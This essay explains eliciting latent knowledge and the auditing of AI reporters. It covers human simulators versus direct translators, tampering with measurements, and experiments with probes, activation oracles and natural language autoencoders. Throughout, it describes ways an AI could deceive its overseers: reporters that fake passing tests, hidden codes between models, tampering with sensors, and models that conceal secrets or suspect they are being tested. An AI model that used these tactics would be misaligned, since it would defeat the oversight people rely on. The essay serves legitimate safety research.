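A human simulator's answers should change suddenly once people can no longer detect a difference. The Alignment Research Center describes a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and then steals the real one. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt after that. The camera records it moving in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator reports a theft every time, while a human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, although the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same.

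For the copying machine, the auditor could use a series of plans that build the copy from carbon with less and less tint. Suppose people can see a tint of 1% or more. A direct translator attached to A gives every plan a 0.9 probability of producing a copy. A human simulator also gives 0.9 when the tint is 1% or more, but gives 0.001 when it is fainter.

The machine might really fail more often with purer carbon, so a drop doesn't prove that the reporter is bad. The auditor can learn more by giving people a colour meter that detects a tint of 0.1% and making sure the predictor's inputs show that they have it. Having the meter doesn't change the machine's success rate, so if the drop moves from 1% to 0.1%, the reporter's answers depend on what people can detect.

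A pass shows that the answers don't depend on the limits of human eyesight, at least in this series. A bad reporter could still pass by giving the answer a person would give about the most similar plan with a visible tint. It would then report 0.9 for the perfect copy even if A's variable had a different value.

This check is also hard to turn into a general rule, because we need a way to measure how similar two situations are. The obvious measure, the distance between the predictor's internal states, can be misleading. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, in which case adding the word "not" barely changes the list but greatly changes the world it describes. Small differences in the world can also grow quickly, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum leaves it in a very different place a few seconds later. In such cases a direct translator's answers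 will change abruptly, and a human simulator's may change more smoothly.

The auditor can also compare inputs that look identical to people but that the predictor distinguishes, such as the copying plan and a plan for real maintenance. A human simulator answers the same way for both. Rewarding reporters whose answers differ would not help much, because a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If people would consider a copy 50% likely, the reporter could answer "copy" for a random half of the plans, so its answers would vary without identifying the dangerous ones.

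### Similar actions with visible effects

People can learn about a plan with hidden effects from related actions whose effects are easier to see. The auditor might stop the plan halfway and open the machine, which could reveal a half-dismantled diamond, or change the plan so that it should produce a tinted copy. Either finding would be strong evidence about what the machine does, and so about whether the variable is right. But it wouldn't show that the reporter is reading that variable, because a human simulator would also change its answer to match people's new suspicion.

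If the auditor finds nothing, the plan may still be dangerous. Christiano objects, in the Alignment Research Center's list of counterexamples, that hidden and visible tampering may resemble each other only in an abstract way that people would not recognise. In a chaotic environment, a change to the 17th action can affect what is possible at the 140th, so the visible version of a plan might need completely different actions. Other plans, like the one protected by a hash, have neighbours that all look harmless. If people reject only the plans with suspicious neighbours, an AI that searches for acceptable plans will be left with plans of this kind.

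Christiano raises similar objections to running experiments afterwards. The AI may have tampered with the experiment's equipment or with the instruments that record the result. Needing the sensors for its own work might not stop it from tampering with them, because it could make a camera send a harmless-looking video and hide the information it needs in fine details that people don't notice.

An experiment can itself do the tampering, so people might allow only experiments simple enough for them to understand. But a human experimenter would then be competing with a much more capable manipulator. Once the machine has gone, no experiment on a perfect copy can help, so the auditor has to study the machine before or during the swap.

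### A separately trained predictor

The auditor can train another predictor with a different design, different data and its own reporter, and record both answers before comparing them. If the second predictor also gives 0.9, A's figure probably isn't an accident of one training run. As with the hundred predictors built like A, the agreement is weaker evidence the more the two have in common.

Agreement between reporters can mislead an auditor. The Alignment Research Center argues that choosing reporters by agreement helps only if some of them are already direct translators. If nine out of ten reporters are human simulators, those nine will agree that the probability of a copy is 0.001, and the one direct translator will appear to be wrong. Disagreement is more useful, because the auditor can search for flawed stones on which two reporters give different answers and then examine those stones.

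A person could also connect A's reporter to a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the planned actions and the forecast footage, which have the same format in every predictor, so it may work as well as before. A direct translator relies on A's particular variables, so it should start giving nonsense. Good performance after the switch therefore suggests that the reporter is a human simulator. But a bad reporter could still pass this test by checking whether it is connected to A and giving nonsense if it isn't.

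### Experiments on reading hidden knowledge

Researchers have tried versions of these checks on real networks. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer questions correctly unless the name "Bob" appeared in the text, and to make systematic errors when it did. They then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate an answer from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

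The researchers tested whether a probe fitted to truthful cases would still find the correct answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in this score between truthful and untruthful contexts. This fell to 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. A model can therefore hold the right answer internally while its output is wrong.

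In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) worked on a problem closer to the SmartVault. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. In one dataset, the measurements are tests that a piece of code passes or fails, and some code passes the tests but is wrong in general. Given only examples in which every measurement looks good, a method has to separate real successes from false ones. Several methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets, but none reached the best possible performance.

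Newer tools use a language model to describe a network's activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after a passage.

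The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave an oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The low scores may partly reflect how the target models stored the facts. When questioned directly, the target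 models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

The oracles often give wrong answers, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they tend to answer even when their confidence is low. This seriously weakens an audit of the perfect copy, where the disagreement is between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. An oracle also doesn't show how it reached its answer, so the auditor would have to audit the oracle too.

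### Checking a description by rebuilding the activations

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, but a natural language autoencoder does not. One model turns an activation into an English description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The test is instead how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

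Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure that quality as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training on written summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

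A description can score high and still omit the fact an auditor wants. If the variable for "copy" accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, leaving it out would lower the score by only about 0.001.

The Alignment Research Center discussed much the same idea in its 2022 contest review, as a plan to reward reporters whose answers help another model guess the predictor's activations. It worried that the two models could develop a private code. The reporter could pass on information through its phrasing, or through its answers to questions that people can't check. For example, when asked whether anyone tampered with the camera, it might answer "yes" or "no" according to the code.

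Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction target doesn't require readable or meaningful text. They keep the descriptions readable with the first stage of training and a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the first stage uses summaries, written by Anthropic's model Claude, of the text that came before each activation. The descriptions therefore start out tied to what a text says, which may differ from what the network infers from it.

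The descriptions contain some invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who isn't in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by changing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the next with "rabbit". The team edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the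 most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses, although it was far from a complete account.

In another experiment, researchers wanted to know whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. They had no right answer to compare the descriptions with, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

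An auditor could similarly check the machine by seeing whether the reporter's probability rises as plans look more like copying. Both A and B would pass, since A would go from 0.001 for maintenance to 0.9 for the copying plan, and B from 0.001 to 0.2. The auditor therefore couldn't tell from this check which figure is right.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later measured how much these descriptions reveal, using texts for which the researchers knew the writer's age, native language or historical period. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify these facts from either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight of the activations it produced while reading the text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, so its activations held information that it didn't report when asked directly.

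*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the activations of Taboo models with those of the original models. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of them. The method was better at detecting models whose training had made them misbehave than a method that looked only at outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

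In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now does more work that could help with AI safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from what such models write. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

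### What the experimenters already know

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden answers. They chose the Taboo words, wrote the rules for Bob's mistakes and knew when the books were published. They kept the answers out of the labels for the probe or oracle, but needed them to calculate scores such as 21% or 89%.

The hidden facts also affect what the model does. A Taboo model, for example, needs its secret word to give good hints. But the perfect copy affects no forecast about the stone, so the predictor may have no variable for it. A tool that finds every Taboo word could still find nothing about the copy, or produce an unfounded answer because the auditor asked for one.

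A better experiment would use a simulated world, such as the Game of Life example, in which the experimenters know a fact that doesn't affect the predictor's observations. They would place a block at column 200 or column 700, train a predictor only on the counts of live cells, and test whether a reporter can find the block's position. They should also include cases where the early counts make one position more likely, and check that the reporter's probabilities match the predictor's. The experiment would test whether a reporter can read a variable that no longer affects any forecast.

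The result might not apply outside the simulation. The Alignment Research Center doubts that people can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and warns that a reporter could translate directly in simulations but do something else in the real world. Success in simulation would still be more relevant to the perfect copy than a high score at Taboo.

### What an auditor could write

Suppose the audit goes as well as it could. The reporter passes every check on flawed stones, and in 1,000 trials on such stones the machine makes 900 copies. The auditor could then write:

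Predictor A gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine took the diamond apart and built a copy. This figure is based on the planned actions and the machine's record on flawed stones. Tests of the finished stone do not support it, because an original would be just as likely to give the same results. Predictor D's answer agrees with A's. Predictor B forecasts every observation as well as A does but gives 0.2, and predictor C does not distinguish a copy from an original. A's figure depends on the assumption that the machine works as often on flawless stones as on flawed ones, and no test can check that assumption.

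The statement describes what the machine probably did and leaves readers to decide whether the result counts as the original diamond. It includes B and C because a reader who saw only A and D would think all the predictors agreed. The auditor should also say whether A and D share a design or training data, since sharing either would make their agreement less informative.

With 900 copies in 1,000 trials, the machine's true success rate on flawed stones is probably between 0.88 and 0.92. The auditor would mislead readers by reporting "0.9, give or take 0.02" for the perfect copy, because that margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the trials. If the machine works differently on flawless stones, the right figure could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

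Because the statement gives the assumption separately, readers who doubt it can calculate their own probability. A reader might think there is a 70% chance that the machine works equally well on flawless stones, and that otherwise it works half the time. That reader's probability of a copy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.
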